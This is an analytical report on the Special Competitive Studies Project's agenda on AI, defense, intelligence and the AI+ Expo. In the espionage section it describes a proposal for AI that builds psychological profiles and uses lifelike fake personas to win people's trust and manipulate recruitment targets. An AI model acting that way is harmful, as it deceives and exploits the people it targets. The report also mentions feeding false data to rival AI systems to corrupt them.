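# The Special Competitive Studies Project: its reports and policy agenda on AI and national competitiveness

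## What is SCSP, and what did its first report argue?

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a non-profit think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that advises the US government on how to compete with China in artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021 and chairs its board. It is privately funded and legally belongs to his family's foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Schmidt also invests in AI companies, which gives him a conflict of interest.

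SCSP focuses on national competitiveness, by which it means a country's ability to turn technology into economic, military and political strength against a rival. That rival is nearly always China.

### From NSCAI to SCSP

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to study what AI means for national security. Schmidt also chaired the commission, which closed on October 1, 2021, and he announced SCSP four days later. Ylli Bajraktari, NSCAI's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. The commission's chief of staff, Michael Gable, its director of operations, Angela Ponmakha, and much of the staff also moved to SCSP. Unlike NSCAI, SCSP has no mandate from Congress and no end date.

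In the preface to SCSP's first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Schmidt and Bajraktari argue for continuing NSCAI's work. They write that NSCAI had left much undone because AI turned out to be only one of several strategically important technologies. SCSP would cover the others as well.

SCSP is modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller set up in the 1950s to define the problems facing the United States early in the Cold War. Henry Kissinger directed that project, and its papers became the book *Prospect for America*. Kissinger also wrote the opening letter to SCSP's report, where he argued that in both periods the country faced an ideological rival and a change in the technology of power. Like the earlier project, SCSP gathers people from government, business and universities into panels and looks for a "working consensus" that politicians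 of either party could act on. Its six panels cover technology platforms, the economy, society, foreign policy, defense and intelligence.

SCSP calls itself nonpartisan, and its 2022 board drew on both parties. Michèle Flournoy and Robert Work had held senior Pentagon posts under Barack Obama, Nadia Schadlow had been a deputy national security adviser to Donald Trump, and Mac Thornberry had chaired the House Armed Services Committee as a Republican.

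Between October 2021 and August 2022, SCSP held 4 board meetings and 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts, and its staff had over 400 further exchanges with outsiders. The experts did not sign the report. SCSP's press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), describes it as the staff's synthesis and says it is not a consensus report, so the number of experts consulted is not evidence that they agreed with it.

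### The argument of the 2022 report

SCSP starts from the premise that competition with China is the defining feature of world politics, and that leadership in a cluster of new technologies is central to it. It then describes a scenario in which the United States loses. China captures most of the value from the next wave of technology, along with the jobs and supply chains. Countries that depend on Chinese networks and platforms, including some US allies, gradually come under Beijing's political influence. Other governments copy China's methods of surveillance and social control. The open internet breaks up, and Chinese equipment leaves power grids, ports and banks exposed to cyberattack. The US military loses its technological edge, and China annexes Taiwan. Finally, Beijing cuts off rare earth minerals and advanced chips (92 percent of which came from Taiwan at the time), and the United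 States falls into a depression.

SCSP claims that this scenario is plausible, though it does not predict all of it, and that even part of it would be bad enough. As evidence, it cites three "battlegrounds" where it says the United States came close to disaster without noticing.

In microchips, American companies kept the profitable design work and let manufacturing go to East Asia. The US government reacted only in 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act put billions of dollars into rebuilding production. In 5G, the fifth generation of wireless networks, Chinese companies were on course to supply much of the world's equipment while the United States had no product ready for the market. American diplomacy and export controls slowed the Chinese companies. In AI, the United States was mainly slow to plan. China launched a national plan in 2017 to lead the world by 2030, and the United States had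 no equivalent until NSCAI wrote one four years later.

SCSP argues that the common fault is that American innovation developed without reference to a rival. After the Second World War, research relied on a partnership between government, industry and universities. Venture capital then changed that partnership and reduced the government's influence, but venture investors mostly avoided expensive, slow fields such as new energy sources. As a result, the country had the world's best software companies and chip designers but could not make its own advanced chips. This diagnosis is the most persuasive part of the report because it explains how a country can be rich in technology and still be vulnerable, and it does not depend on the darker parts of the scenario.

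SCSP calls 2025 to 2030 the decisive window because companies and countries will settle in those years on the dominant platforms in AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and energy, and the European Union and China will write rules that others may have to follow. The Chinese military is also building the capacity to invade Taiwan within the decade. China's population and economy face a decline that only technology could offset, so its leaders may take more risks before 2030. In the United States, a new presidential term would begin in 2025, and the administration would need recommendations ready to use.

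The point about decline deserves some suspicion. It means that China counts as a threat whether it grows stronger and may dominate or weakens and may gamble. Both claims could be true, but together they are difficult to disprove because opposite evidence leads to the same conclusion.

What the United States should do about all this takes the form of six challenges, which SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda*, the report's summary chapter, sets out one by one:

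1. Innovation. The government, companies and universities should choose critical technologies together, write an action plan with concrete goals for each, and pool public and private money behind it. SCSP notes that no existing body does this.
2. The economy. A "techno-industrial strategy" would pay for digital infrastructure, train and attract skilled workers, rebuild manufacturing of critical inputs, protect American leadership in finance and push back against Chinese technology theft and subsidies.
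3. AI governance. Existing agencies should regulate AI sector by sector and concentrate on high-consequence uses, those with large effects on people or society.
4. Foreign policy. Most countries do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing, so the United States and its allies have to offer them networks and services that are both trustworthy and affordable.
5. Defense. SCSP proposes Offset-X, a military strategy for countering China's forces with new technology and new ways of operating.
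6. Intelligence. The spy agencies should master the new tools themselves and follow foreign technology as closely as they follow foreign armies.

The first three concern how the country invents, builds and governs technology at home, and SCSP treats them as the foundation for the others. Few of these items are specific enough to cost or write into a bill. SCSP admitted this, saying that the 2022 report would supply the "why" and the "what" and that detailed action plans would follow.

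### The 2024 *Vision* and the arrival of AGI

Two months after the report appeared, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and SCSP made generative AI its main focus. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though SCSP concedes that the exact definition keeps changing.

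SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) is modeled on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that laid out American strategy toward the Soviet Union, and like that paper it compares courses of action. SCSP argues that staying on the present course would fail to deter America's rivals and that isolation would leave them unopposed. It recommends mobilizing the technology, economies and armed forces of the "free world". SCSP would raise federal spending on research and development from 0.73 percent of GDP in 2022 to 1 percent by 2030, and set up a White House council to coordinate technology strategy.

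The document names six fields in which the United States must lead: next-generation AI, biotechnology, advanced networks, advanced computing, next-generation energy and advanced manufacturing. The AI field includes AGI. The six are nearly the same as those SCSP picked in 2022, but SCSP now describes a greater threat, grouping China with Russia, Iran and North Korea in an "Axis of Disruptors". This time SCSP describes victory as well as defeat, and it bases its hopes on "innovation power", its term for the power a country gains by inventing and adopting new technology faster than others.

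### Who is ahead?

In its 2022 report, SCSP assessed whether the United States or China led in each of nine technologies. It put China ahead in 5G, commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium battery production. It gave the United States modest leads in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space and cloud computing, but warned that China could take these leads. It also gave the United States a small lead in AI, with China catching up quickly. SCSP called all nine judgments "initial assessments" in a footnote and acknowledged that others read the evidence differently.

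SCSP returned to the question in *Welcome to the Arena*, published in January 2025 for the incoming Trump administration. The report rates who leads in each of twelve technologies and which way the trend points, and states how confident SCSP is in each rating. Seven of the nine earlier judgments have some counterpart in it.

| Technology | 2022 judgment | 2025 rating (confidence) | 2025 trend (confidence) |
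|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Small US lead | Contested (moderate) | Contested (moderate) |
| 5G | China ahead | China ahead (high) | Toward China (high) |
| Commercial drones | China ahead | China ahead (high) | Toward China (high) |
| Batteries | China ahead | China ahead (high) | Contested (low) |
| Quantum computing | Modest US lead | US ahead (moderate) | Contested (moderate) |
| Biotechnology | Modest US lead | Biopharmaceuticals contested (moderate); synthetic biology US ahead (low) | Contested (moderate); toward US (low) |
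| Commercial space | Modest US lead | Low-orbit satellites contested (moderate) | Toward US (moderate) |
| Cloud computing | Modest US lead | No rating | No rating |
| Offensive hypersonic weapons | China ahead | No rating | No rating |

In its other ratings, SCSP put China ahead in advanced manufacturing and the United States ahead in semiconductors, fusion energy and internet platforms. It judged that China had not overtaken the United States in any field where the US had a modest lead in 2022, although biopharmaceuticals and satellites had become contested.

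The ratings in China's favor rest on measurable quantities. In 2023 China had the capacity to make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries, against 93 in the United States. The Chinese company DJI held over 90 percent of the world market for consumer drones. Some other ratings fit their evidence less well. SCSP rates low-orbit satellites as contested but says the United States has a "commanding lead", with about 6,764 Starlink satellites in orbit against two Chinese launches of 18 satellites each. In synthetic biology, it credits China with 70 percent of the world's fermentation capacity and the United States with 34 percent, which total more than 100 percent. The American figure comes from a source on protein fermentation, so the two numbers probably measure different things.

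The oddest rating is for AI, which SCSP calls contested even though the key findings at the front of the same document say that the United States still leads. Most of the evidence also points to an American lead. US private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times China's, and a handful of American companies had produced most of the world's foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. SCSP's evidence for China is that it has the largest number of language model developers, that Alibaba's open Qwen models are popular, and that a new model from the start-up DeepSeek reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. SCSP also writes that Chinese models were competing with "second-tier" American ones, which implies that they trailed the best American models. It sets no threshold at which a lead becomes contested, so the rating may just mean that the lead looked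 unsafe. SCSP's later *Tech Scorecard Methodology* promises a standardized and repeatable way to measure the same kind of advantage, which the earlier ratings lacked.

### What one can check by now

No single number settles the judgment on AI, as SCSP's own assessments of open models show. In May 2024, SCSP expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to keep trailing the best closed ones. Eight months later, it wrote that leading Chinese firms had built open models on par with closed American ones. The same chapter described Chinese models as competing with America's second tier. These two descriptions are consistent only if "on par" means equal to closed American models that are not the best.

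A single rating for "AI" therefore covers at least two races, one to build the most capable model and one to supply the models that other people build on. Based on SCSP's evidence from January 2025, the 2022 phrase "a small lead" describes the first race better than "contested," which fairly describes the second.

A comparison of models also leaves out computing power, money and adoption (the use of a technology by government, the military and business). National competitiveness in SCSP's sense depends on these at least as much as on the models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which builds its own index of competition across AI hardware and software, warns that the metrics keep shifting.

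Other outside assessments support SCSP's general view that different countries lead in different fields. According to *Tech Edge* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, China made progress in AI during 2025 despite a chip shortage and had breakthroughs in robotics and quantum computing, but still could not produce a certified jet engine. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, also disputes the old belief in a decisive American lead, according to the Lowy Institute's *Catching up and pulling ahead* (2026). The commission exists to look for risks from China, so its agreement with SCSP is weaker evidence than a neutral body's would be.

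One piece of the losing scenario has partly come true. In 2022 SCSP imagined Beijing cutting off rare earths, and CSIS reports that China used its control of rare earth processing as a weapon in 2025. Other forecasts can be checked later. SCSP cites projections that the United States will make 28 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips in 2032, up from none in 2022, and that China will make 39 percent of older types by 2027.

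The claim behind SCSP's sense of urgency is much harder to test. SCSP writes that by the end of the decade "we will know" whether free expression or censorship shapes the world, and that the technology competition will decide this. The claim assumes that technical leadership brings market dominance, dominance makes other countries dependent, dependence gives Beijing political leverage, and leverage spreads authoritarian government. Market shares are easy to measure, but political leverage is harder. As evidence that dependence gives leverage, SCSP asserts that countries reliant on Chinese technology already vote differently in international bodies and change their position on Taiwan, but it cites no study. A researcher could compare voting records before and after a country bought Chinese networks, but would have to separate the networks' effect from that of Chinese loans and trade.

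SCSP names no index of democracy or threshold for the last step, and it does not say how to separate the influence of technology from that of wars, recessions or bad leaders. Its own evidence is also at odds with a simple link between technology and democracy. The 2022 report notes that the governments of India and Indonesia, two of the world's three largest democracies, were asserting intrusive control over digital information, but it does not attribute this to Chinese technology. If democracies can restrict the internet for their own reasons, online freedom could shrink even if the United States won all of SCSP's technology races.

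## What does SCSP want the government and the military to do with AI?

SCSP wants every federal agency to start using AI now, as it argued in a 2023 report on generative AI. It also wants the armed forces to reorganize around AI, which it argued for in Offset-X, a strategy it published in 2022 and revised in 2025.

### The 2023 report on generative AI

After the release of ChatGPT, SCSP set up a task force of researchers and some of the companies that build the largest models, led by the computer scientists Andrew Moore and Tom Mitchell. *Generative AI*, published in September 2023, includes the task force's recommendations. The companies had a commercial stake in the result, because SCSP urges every branch, department and agency of the government to experiment with products like theirs.

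The second half of the report consists of six memos to the president, Congress and senior officials, on innovation, governance, the economy, foreign policy, defense and intelligence. SCSP groups its advice into three "moves":

1. Set the conditions. The government widens access to data and computing power, helps train skilled people and invests where private money is lacking.
2. Shape the terrain. The government brings companies and allies together to write rules for AI at home and abroad.
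3. Accelerate implementation. Agencies use generative AI in their own work, from paperwork to military operations.

In its innovation memo, SCSP ties "innovation power" to a feedback loop it calls a flywheel. Scientists use AI to run experiments faster and more cheaply. Some of the results improve AI, which speeds up the next round of research, in medicine or energy as well as in computing. If the loop works, a small early lead grows, so SCSP concludes that the first nation to master it will gain military, economic and cultural power. SCSP asks for new technology-focused institutions, "moonshot" projects and more money to make the American lead last.

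SCSP's evidence covers only the first pass through this loop. The group cites research in which programmers worked up to twice as fast with AI tools, a gain in one kind of task. An early lead will grow only if the gains also stay in the country that made them, and SCSP itself warned that open-source models could help Chinese companies catch up.

SCSP's most concrete requests are in its economy memo, *Building the Generative Economy*, and concern computing power, data and people. SCSP wants the government to secure access to computing power through cloud companies and protect the American lead in chips. That lead gave Washington leverage. By one estimate SCSP cites, the American company Nvidia held up to 95 percent of China's market for graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, in 2022. For data, SCSP wants a national plan for digital infrastructure, rules on privacy and usage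 that the public trusts, and large, high-quality data sets for university researchers. For people, it wants immigration reform to attract AI specialists, a national commission on automation and the future of work, and guidelines for using generative AI in classrooms.

SCSP expects AI to raise productivity. It cites a study in which customer service agents with AI tools were 14 percent more productive than colleagues without them, and a forecast that generative AI could add $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. It concedes that such forecasts are "not an exact science".

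The defense memo addressed Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon had created in August 2023 to bring generative AI into the armed forces. SCSP gave the task force four priorities: helping commanders make better decisions than their opponents, improving operations, developing talent and finding defenses against new threats. The memo proposed a Defense Experimentation Unit, where the military would try out AI models in its operations and keep refining them. It also proposed models trained on military information and jargon, and a platform that would split a request into tasks, choose the right tools and complete the work with partial or full autonomy.

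### Offset-X

Offset-X takes its name from three earlier "offset" strategies, in which the US military used technology such as stealth aircraft and precision weapons to make up for its rivals' strengths. SCSP outlined Offset-X in its first report and described it in full a month later in *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* (2022).

The strategy responds to a Chinese plan called "system destruction warfare". China's military has studied American wars for two decades and concluded that US forces depend on the networks that connect them. It would therefore attack sensors, communications and supply lines first, so that ships and aircraft could no longer work together. It has also built many missiles that can reach American bases and ships across the region, and dense air defenses to keep US forces out.

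SCSP proposes distributed operations to counter China's missiles. The United States would spread its forces out in small units with their own weapons, supplies and intelligence, rather than mass them where China can find and hit them. The units would share information when they could and act alone when cut off.

Human-machine collaboration means sharing mental work with software. For example, a computer sorts surveillance data so that an officer has more time to judge what the enemy intends. This is a response to China's ambition to overtake the United States by using AI to fight faster. Human-machine teaming puts people and machines into combat together, as when a few operators direct a swarm of cheap drones. The swarm can overwhelm air defenses that would destroy a smaller number of expensive aircraft, and drones are lost instead of people. SCSP wanted the first teaming systems by 2025,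 advanced collaboration tools by 2027 and both in daily use by 2030.

Software matters because China has worked to match American guided weapons and networks, which gives the advantage to the side that updates its systems faster. SCSP recommends creating military careers for programmers, letting frontline units write their own software, and speeding up security approvals for new programs.

Resilience is the most direct response to system destruction warfare. The military would have backups for every link in its sensing, communications, weapons and supply, including many cheap satellites in place of a few expensive ones. Interoperability, the ability of allied forces to fight as one, exploits a Chinese weakness, since China's only formal ally is North Korea. But America's technology could advance faster than its allies', and SCSP accepts that closing the gap means taking "far greater risks"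 in sharing secrets.

The other initiatives would help Chinese citizens get around censorship in wartime, disrupt China's military command, base war plans on what industry can produce, tie the Pentagon more closely to private companies and investors, and develop ways to defeat enemy AI.

Drones and software are easy to buy, so the strategy depends on the United States being able to use them better than China can. In a paper with the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, SCSP (2024) argued that this is likely because American and British forces trust junior soldiers to improvise, while corruption, censorship and promotion for loyalty hold back authoritarian armies.

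The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument. In 2022 SCSP used the Russian army as an example of those authoritarian faults. But in *Adaptation War*, a study SCSP published in 2025, Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who advises SCSP, finds that Russia as well as Ukraine has "learned how to learn" in battle, and that America's adversaries now pass such lessons to one another. If Russia's authoritarian army can learn this way, China's may be able to as well. Ryan advises the Pentagon to spend more on studying how the Russian and Ukrainian armies did it.

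### The Taiwan war games

In 2023 SCSP and RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, ran three war games to find technology that could help defend Taiwan by 2027, the year by which US intelligence believes China's military has orders to be ready to invade. The organizers' account is Mitre and Bajraktari (2023), in *These technologies could defeat China’s missile barrage and defend Taiwan*. (Ylber Bajraktari, the co-author, is an SCSP adviser and not its chief executive, Ylli.)

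The main players were engineers and executives from Silicon Valley companies, defense start-ups and traditional contractors. Military experts and Taiwanese representatives informed them. In the first game, the players identified the hardest problems. In the second, they came up with 82 solutions and narrowed them to 17. In the third, they explored how those 17 would affect US operations, and a panel of American, Taiwanese and Australian officials judged which looked most promising.

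Most of the ideas used existing technology, and the quickest gains came from software and better information. One idea was cheap drones that imitate valuable ships and aircraft, so that China wastes missiles on them. Another was sea mines that move into the path of an invasion fleet, though the software to make them act as a swarm did not yet exist. A third was a translation app that works offline, because fewer than a third of Taiwanese speak English and few American soldiers speak Mandarin.

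RAND then modeled the war with and without the 17 solutions. Without them, the United States lost more than a hundred of its most advanced fighters, mostly to missiles that hit them on the ground. With them, it lost about half as many in the first five days, while Chinese fighter losses rose by about 70 percent. China also lost at least two-thirds of its amphibious forces, up from about half.

These figures estimate how much the solutions would help, assuming they work. Mitre and Bajraktari warn that the results depend on many assumptions and could vary widely. The reported gains are for the whole package, so they don't show which items to buy first. The organizers acknowledge that China could buy much of the same technology. Some of the players worked for companies that might sell the Pentagon these products.

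RAND's fuller report, *Harnessing the Power of Private Sector Innovation to Defeat a Chinese Invasion* (Ryseff, Lin and colleagues, 2024), also presents 17 solutions. It adds little independent support because RAND was one of the two organizers and the lead author, James Ryseff, later became SCSP's defense director.

### The 2025 papers on war and espionage

Ryseff also co-wrote the revised strategy, *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025). It opens with a fictional American defeat over Taiwan in 2027 and reduces the original strategy to three technologies: sensors, AI and autonomy. Sensors would collect data, AI would find patterns in it and propose actions, and swarms of cheap machines would carry out those actions, creating a "largely automated warfighting system".

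This goes well beyond the 2022 version, which stressed human supervision and made no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons. To pay for the change, Lyons and colleagues would set aside at least 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget for innovation. They suggest a new command to link military planning with buying new technology, and another to defend and fight in the "digital domain". They also want the country to build factories that can raise output quickly in a war, and to rely less on stockpiles.

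SCSP claims that events since 2022 have "validated" its original strategy. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East do show that cheap drones and fast software updates matter. They are less informative about a war over Taiwan, where US forces would have to fight across an ocean.

In intelligence, the boldest proposal is SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by Adam Leslie, an Australian intelligence veteran, and Aaron Brown, a former CIA case officer. A case officer recruits and runs spies, and the paper examines how AI could change that job within one to three years. According to AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans, Leslie and Brown envisage AI that builds psychological profiles from people's digital traces and wins their trust through lifelike fake personas. It could hold hundreds of conversations at once and tailor a recruitment pitch to each person's grievances.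 NewsUSA (2025) reports that Leslie and Brown want people to keep control at critical points, including the final decision to recruit, but a machine might have spent months manipulating the target by then.

Mulligan (2026), a former case officer now at RAND, takes a different view of AI's effect on spying in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal. Mulligan expects AI to flood the world with fabrications and make electronic communication less secure. Human officers who can test a source over years would then become more valuable, as would old methods such as dead drops, where spies leave messages in a hidden place. If Mulligan is right about communications, the online contacts that Leslie and Brown propose would be among the easiest to expose.

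### What the government later did

The policy that most resembles Offset-X is the Replicator Initiative, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched in August 2023. It aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose, according to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*. SCSP had called for large numbers of such machines ten months earlier. But Replicator could easily have come about without SCSP, because the idea was already common in the Pentagon. SCSP's own report cited military experiments with drone swarms and a Marine Corps plan for dispersed forces.

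The same caution applies to crediting SCSP with changes in intelligence. In 2023 SCSP urged the spy agencies to adopt AI immediately. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, later told an SCSP conference that the agency had more than 300 AI projects and had produced its first AI-assisted intelligence report, according to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. But the CIA's interest in AI began long before SCSP existed. Mulligan notes that the agency was already worrying about Soviet work on AI in 1964. The Pentagon also created Task Force Lima before SCSP published its advice, so SCSP cannot be credited with that either.

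SCSP's efforts to reach decision-makers are better documented than any effect on their decisions. Its advisers wrote SCSP's *Defense Paper Series 2025* for the team drafting the National Defense Strategy, and Ryan confirms in *Adaptation War* that an early version of his study was part of the series. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* proposed a new National Security Act, the first since 1947. Neither document shows that the government took SCSP's advice. SCSP also hoped Offset-X would be the framework for the next annual defense bill, but three years later Lyons and colleagues called the Pentagon's progress "uneven", particularly in building new technology into its forces.

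### The problem of unreliable systems

The main objection to adopting AI quickly in the military is that it makes mistakes, and in war a mistake can kill the wrong people or widen the conflict. SCSP concedes that generative AI can produce false information, but it argued in 2023 that the models would probably improve a great deal within months or years and that people would have to learn to recognize their limits in the meantime. SCSP also argues that delay is dangerous because China will not wait, and it wrote that "We must not be paralyzed by a desire to eliminate every risk." Offset-X names human supervision, the laws of war, and the Pentagon's existing tests and legal reviews as safeguards.

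Human supervision is the weakest part of this reply. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari argue in their letter introducing the 2025 strategy that no person can absorb all the information in a modern battle or direct a million drones, and that only AI can overcome this limit. But an officer who cannot absorb the information will also struggle to spot the AI's errors. Jamming could cut the officer off from the AI, which is why the Belfer Center report calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for defending Taiwan.

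Enemies will also try to cause errors. SCSP recommends feeding false data to Chinese AI so that Chinese soldiers stop trusting it, and China could do the same to American systems. SCSP's case for speed is therefore strongest for translation, logistics and office work, where someone can check the output before anyone acts on it. It is much weaker for choosing targets at machine speed.

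## How do the AI+ Expo and the commissions promote the agenda?

SCSP also tries to bring together the people who could carry out its agenda. Since 2024 it has run the AI+ Expo, a yearly trade show in Washington where technology companies, the military and government agencies exhibit. In March 2026 it added two commissions, one on quantum technology and one on robotics. Both are private study groups whose leaders include senators.

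### The AI+ Expo

The Expo is free to attend. Bajraktari's reason for holding it is that "Washington is not a tech city", yet officials there make technology policy (Goldman, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, Fortune).

The first AI+ Expo, in May 2024, had more than 150 exhibitors and 200 sessions, according to The Washington Times (2024). SCSP planned to publish its *Vision for Competitiveness* after the event. Defense was prominent from the start. The Wire China's *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024) describes a former submarine officer at the stand of the data-analysis company Palantir, showing visitors an alarming scenario in the waters around Kinmen, an island that Taiwan governs. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's name for putting civilian technology to military use. Poulson's *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize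 against China* (2024) reports that Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, said on the main stage that the debate over Silicon Valley's role in defense was over.

The show has grown since then. Content Engine's *Exiger Partners with SCSP’s AI+ Expo*, a press release from a company that works with the Expo, reports visitors from 84 countries and 36 sponsors in 2025. SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027*, a page advertising booths for the next edition, gives the latest figures, which appear to be the totals for 2026.

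| Edition | Exhibitors | Speakers | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 150 | Hundreds | No figure | The Washington Times |
| June 2025 | 176 | More than 500 | More than 15,000 | Content Engine |
| May 2026 | More than 200 | More than 600 | More than 18,000 registered | SCSP |

The 2026 attendance figure counts registrations, and some people who register for a free event don't attend, so attendance may have grown less than the table suggests. The George Washington University events calendar had advertised more than 20,000 attendees.

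Companies and government officials come to the Expo to meet each other. In 2025 Tesla demonstrated self-driving cars while Elon Musk was pressing lawmakers on the rules for them. OpenAI promoted a model it had just installed on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, gave a keynote and told Goldman he wanted to reach executives who decide where to invest. The small-business office of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also attended, according to DARPA's *AI+ Expo* (2025). In 2026 the exhibitors included Microsoft, Google, Meta, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy. SCSP's *Schedule at a Glance* lists the acting secretary of labor and a member of the Federal Communications Commission among the speakers. Students could get career advice from OpenAI, IBM and the Department of Labor, according to SCSP's *The Countdown is On*.

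Goldman calls this "soft lobbying". Schmidt was more direct in his 2025 keynote, where he described a military built around drones, with one layer to watch the ground and another to bomb whatever the first found. He said many of the companies that wanted to build such systems were at the show, and that he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to their industry. A day after that article, Goldman (2025) concluded that the big AI companies were joining the government as well as lobbying it, in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*.

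The Expo has also drawn protest. Poulson reports in *Code Pink disrupts former Google CEO's interview at his DC AI expo* that the anti-war group Code Pink interrupted Schmidt's 2025 talk over his support for Israel's military during the war in Gaza. There was some dissent on the show floor too, where the International Committee of the Red Cross had a booth and asked visitors whether AI makes wars better or worse.

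Reporters had less freedom than exhibitors. In *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions*, Poulson describes how he and other journalists had to negotiate to get back into the 2025 Expo after one of them questioned Palantir on camera about a contract with the immigration authorities. SCSP told them that filming without explicit permission broke the rules of attendance. About an hour later, it permanently ejected one of the journalists after he questioned a former head of Israeli military intelligence. Poulson also writes that Palantir staff intimidated Caroline Haskins, who had covered the 2024 Expo for The Guardian. Poulson was a party to the dispute, and many trade shows restrict filming, but the rule is awkward for an event that aims to educate the public about AI.

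Attendance figures and guest lists show that SCSP can put its donors' and exhibitors' priorities in front of senior officials every year, but they are not enough to determine whether a meeting at the Expo ever changed a law or a contract.

### Two commissions that Congress did not create

The Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy began on March 5, 2026. Quantum technology uses the behavior of matter at very small scales for computing, sensing and secure communication. Bajraktari leads the commission with Senators Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico. In its announcement, SCSP gave the fourteen members three tasks: building a secure industrial base, protecting the country's advantage in information, and bringing quantum machines into use sooner by combining them with ordinary computers.

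The other eleven members include the chief executives of the quantum companies IonQ and SandboxAQ and the head of Google's quantum laboratory. The three from public institutions are the directors of the Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories, both headquartered in Luján's state, and the head of DARPA's microelectronics office.

Twelve days later SCSP (2026) launched the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing. Bajraktari co-chairs it with Senators Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan. It has fourteen other members and four "pillars":

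1. A national framework to coordinate public and private investment.
2. More technicians and robotics engineers, and new skills for existing workers.
3. Measurable targets for the use of robots in industry.
4. Policies and capital to support American makers of robots, software and parts.

SCSP's robotics commission has no legal powers, and no agency has to respond to its reports. Its name closely resembles that of NSCAI, which Congress did create, and the senators add to the official look. Martijn Rasser, an SCSP vice president, said that SCSP leads the commission and is its only funder (Demaitre, 2026, *SCSP launches National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing*). When Demaitre asked whether the commission would submit its report to a particular government body, Rasser replied that SCSP would publish the reports and brief people in government, industry and universities.

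The National Commission on Robotics Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Jennifer McClellan and Bob Latta introduced in the House in February 2026, would set up a commission with more authority than a private group has. The commission would have a professional staff and could obtain information from any federal agency, according to *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. It would owe an interim report within one year and a final report within two. The access to agency information matters most, because a private group has to rely on what agencies publish or choose to share.

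The House bill had not passed by April. Demaitre (2026) reported in *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress* that four senators introduced a companion bill in early June. Later that month, the national commission was still only a proposal. One of the senators, Young, co-chairs SCSP's quantum commission. Brendan Schulman of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, a member of SCSP's robotics commission, also endorsed the bill. Both men evidently see room for a public commission beside SCSP's private ones. SCSP's robotics commission has the advantage of speed, since it plans to finish in March 2027, and it could give a later public commission a draft to start from.

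### Robotics, from memo to commission

SCSP had decided on most of its robotics policy before it appointed the commission. Its *National Robotics Strategy*, a February 2025 memo to President Trump, argued that the United States led in robot software and AI but was weak at making and deploying robots. China had installed more industrial robots in 2023 than the rest of the world combined, while only 12 percent of American factories used any.

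The first of the memo's three objectives is a set of national goals. The White House would write a robotics strategy, the Pentagon would build a network of AI-run factories that could switch products during a war, and the government would encourage clusters of robot production with tax credits, grants and loans.

The second is adoption. SCSP wants tax breaks for companies that buy robots and easier access to capital for small and medium-sized manufacturers, which make up 98 percent of the industrial base. It also proposes a "data foundry", a trusted third party that would collect industrial data from companies and share it among them. Developers can train language models on text from the internet, but no comparable store of data exists for teaching robots how objects move and how to handle them. SCSP argues that China has an advantage because it can compel its companies to share such data.

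The third is independence from China. SCSP wants to restrict Chinese robot components, which it says could leak data or allow sabotage, and to stop Americans from investing in Chinese robotics companies. It cites Unitree, a Chinese start-up that received money from a subsidiary of an American fund and, according to SCSP, now develops robots for China's military. SCSP also wants Japan, South Korea and the European Union to adopt similar barriers, to give companies outside China a large shared market.

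In July 2026 the US government banned foreign-made humanoid robots, according to AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). SCSP's memo had pointed in this direction, but so had a Senate bill that would bar federal agencies from buying humanoid robots from suppliers to the Chinese military. If the ban also applies to allied countries, it would work against the shared market that SCSP wanted.

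### How the Tech Scorecard reaches its verdict

After the memo, SCSP assessed the competition in robotics with its Tech Scorecard, which it developed to replace its earlier ratings of who leads in each technology. Based on five dimensions, SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* concludes that China holds a "decisive lead" in robotics for advanced manufacturing, and that the lead will probably grow unless the United States acts.

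| Dimension | Leader | SCSP's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation leadership | United States, narrowly | Strongest in simulation and in the AI models that control robots; China has recently filed five times as many humanoid patents |
| Industrial capacity | China | Larger output and control of parts and raw materials |
| Market ecosystem | China | 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024; the US leads in venture capital |
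| Talent pipeline | China | About 100 new robotics degree programs; the US still attracts the top researchers |
| National leverage | China | A coordinated state plan; the US has no national strategy |

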